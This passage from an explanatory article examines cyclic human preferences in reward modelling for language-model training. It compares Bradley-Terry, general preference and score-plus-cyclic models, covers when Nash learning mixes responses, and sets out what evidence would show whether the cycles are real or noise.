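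Results on ordinary data are mixed. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the best vector length raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers then trained policies with each kind of model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' answers with its own. Policies trained with the general preference model had a higher win rate than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. Their answers were also longer, and after a correction for length, their win rate was lower in ten of the 12. The researchers suggest that fuller answers may be better, but the general preference model may have favoured length more strongly.

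### Separating the score from the cycle

Two numbers per response are too few to represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three members. On the circle, a response beats only those within the half-turn on one side of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit into one half. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, address this by giving each response both a score and a vector:

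s(A over B) = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic part

The cyclic part has the same form as the general preference model. A response with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle without disturbing the cycle. Longer vectors can sometimes do this too. Huang and colleagues argue that no fixed length works for every cycle, but their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance.

In theory, there is only one way to make this split. A response's score is its average log odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. For the group with majorities of 70%, 70% and 60%, the scores are 0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C:

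| Comparison | Log odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

The size of the cyclic part shows how cyclic a dataset is only if the trained model fully separates that part from the ordinary ranking. This requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking.

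They also tested the method on constructed data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response beat the rest, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model learned the dominant response faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response, and finished with higher accuracy. With only two numbers per response, the general preference model failed to learn the cycle.

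The differences were small on RewardBench 2:

| Preference model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus cyclic part, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Removing individual design features from the combined model changed its average by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so a gain of about one point is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps. The benchmark is also a poor test for cyclic preferences because it has right answers.

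For policy training, Huang and colleagues start with the score and introduce the cyclic part gradually. In round t, they multiply the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has no effect in the first round, and in the third its weight is about a quarter of the score's. With the smaller preference model, the length-corrected win rate after three rounds was 44.75% on this schedule, compared with 43% when both parts had full weight throughout. Since the best result came with less weight on the cyclic part, the combined model may have helped for reasons other than cycles.

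### When does the Nash solution give more than one response?

Developers might want a policy that varies its answers when people disagree. Liu and colleagues prove that, with no tied pairs and a negligible penalty, Nash learning's solution mixes responses if and only if no response beats every other one by majority vote. Any such mixture contains at least three responses.

A preference cycle does not always make the Nash solution randomize among responses. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%, so the Nash solution always gives the fourth. More generally, the solution uses only responses from the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. A cycle among responses outside this group, like the one among three of the weaker models in Chatbot Arena, has no effect on the solution.

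The mixing preserves minority preferences only in some cases, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the Nash solution always gives A, as RLHF would without a penalty. In another of their examples, two of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. RLHF would choose A, which everyone ranks first or second, while Nash learning would always choose C, which two of the five rank last. Even a mixture can leave out a response that belongs to a cycle. In a four-way cycle with two-to-one majorities, the solution gives each of three responses a third of the time and never gives the fourth, although most people prefer the fourth to one of those three.

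They also prove that a response that beats all others becomes rarer as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, and it falls faster with larger panels. Like their result on cycles, this applies to the votes of a fixed panel; the whole population does have a winner in their model. A policy trained on a small panel's votes might therefore mix responses only because of who was on the panel.

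### Could a more flexible model fit noise?

Few people repeat a cyclic preference when researchers ask the same questions again, and random error can explain many of the cycles in single labels. A model that can represent cycles may therefore learn patterns that would disappear with more data. In one possible example, PaLM 2 judged summaries and preferred RLHF to a self-play version of Nash learning (51.1%), self-play to a version that averaged past policies (51.2%), and the averaging version to RLHF (51.0%). These small margins could easily be due to chance, but a flexible enough preference model would learn them as a cycle.

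More flexible models also need more data. For nine responses, an unrestricted model has to estimate 36 separate probabilities instead of eight score differences. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the responses are about equally good, estimating each pair separately takes 4.5 times as many labels for the same precision, because comparing A with B then provides no information about A and C. The increase is probably smaller for neural networks, since they also learn from similar responses to other prompts.

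A false cycle among nearly equal responses does little harm, because a mixture of them is about as good as any one. A false cycle does more harm when cognitive load shifts a comparison between responses that differ in quality. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% would prefer A to C if they read both carefully. But A is long, so only 45% of the labels favour it over C. A reward model still ranks the responses A, B, C, because it combines all three comparisons. The Nash solution treats the shifted labels as a real preference and outputs C, the worst response, 40% of the time.

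The benchmark results suggest that letting a reward model represent cycles does little harm to its performance in practice. With about 80,000 training pairs, the 8-billion-parameter general preference model did about as well on RewardBench 2 as the Bradley-Terry model, with no clear gain from this ability.

The main reply to the objection is that a reward model has to fit the preferences of a group. Condorcet's example of three raters shows that pooled preferences can be cyclic even if every person has a consistent ranking. Collecting more labels would only confirm such a cycle, so it isn't noise in the sense the objection requires. But the example doesn't show that pooled cycles are common enough among real responses to justify a new training method.

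### What evidence would decide the question?

Researchers would need to sample many sets of three responses from a policy in the usual way, without selecting for cycles, and collect human labels for all three pairs in each set. They could then check whether cycles found in one half of the raters recur in the other half. If raters were evenly split on every pair, a cycle from the first half would recur in the same direction about 12.5% of the time. If the true preferences formed a cycle, with a 60% majority on each pair, it would recur about 92% of the time with 100 separate raters for each pair. Asking some raters about all three pairs twice would show whether individual raters have cyclic preferences or the cycles appear only when raters' labels are pooled.

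Researchers could use the same labels to test the models more fairly, by training a Bradley-Terry model and a more flexible one on increasing numbers of labels and comparing their predictions for new raters. If the flexible model mainly fits noise, it should predict worse with few labels and only match the Bradley-Terry model with many. If the cycles are real, it should become more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model as the labels increase, especially on the sets of responses where the cycles recurred.

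A model that predicts preferences more accurately may not produce a better policy. To test whether it does, people would need to compare answers of roughly equal length from the resulting policies, with results reported separately for raters who hold minority views.
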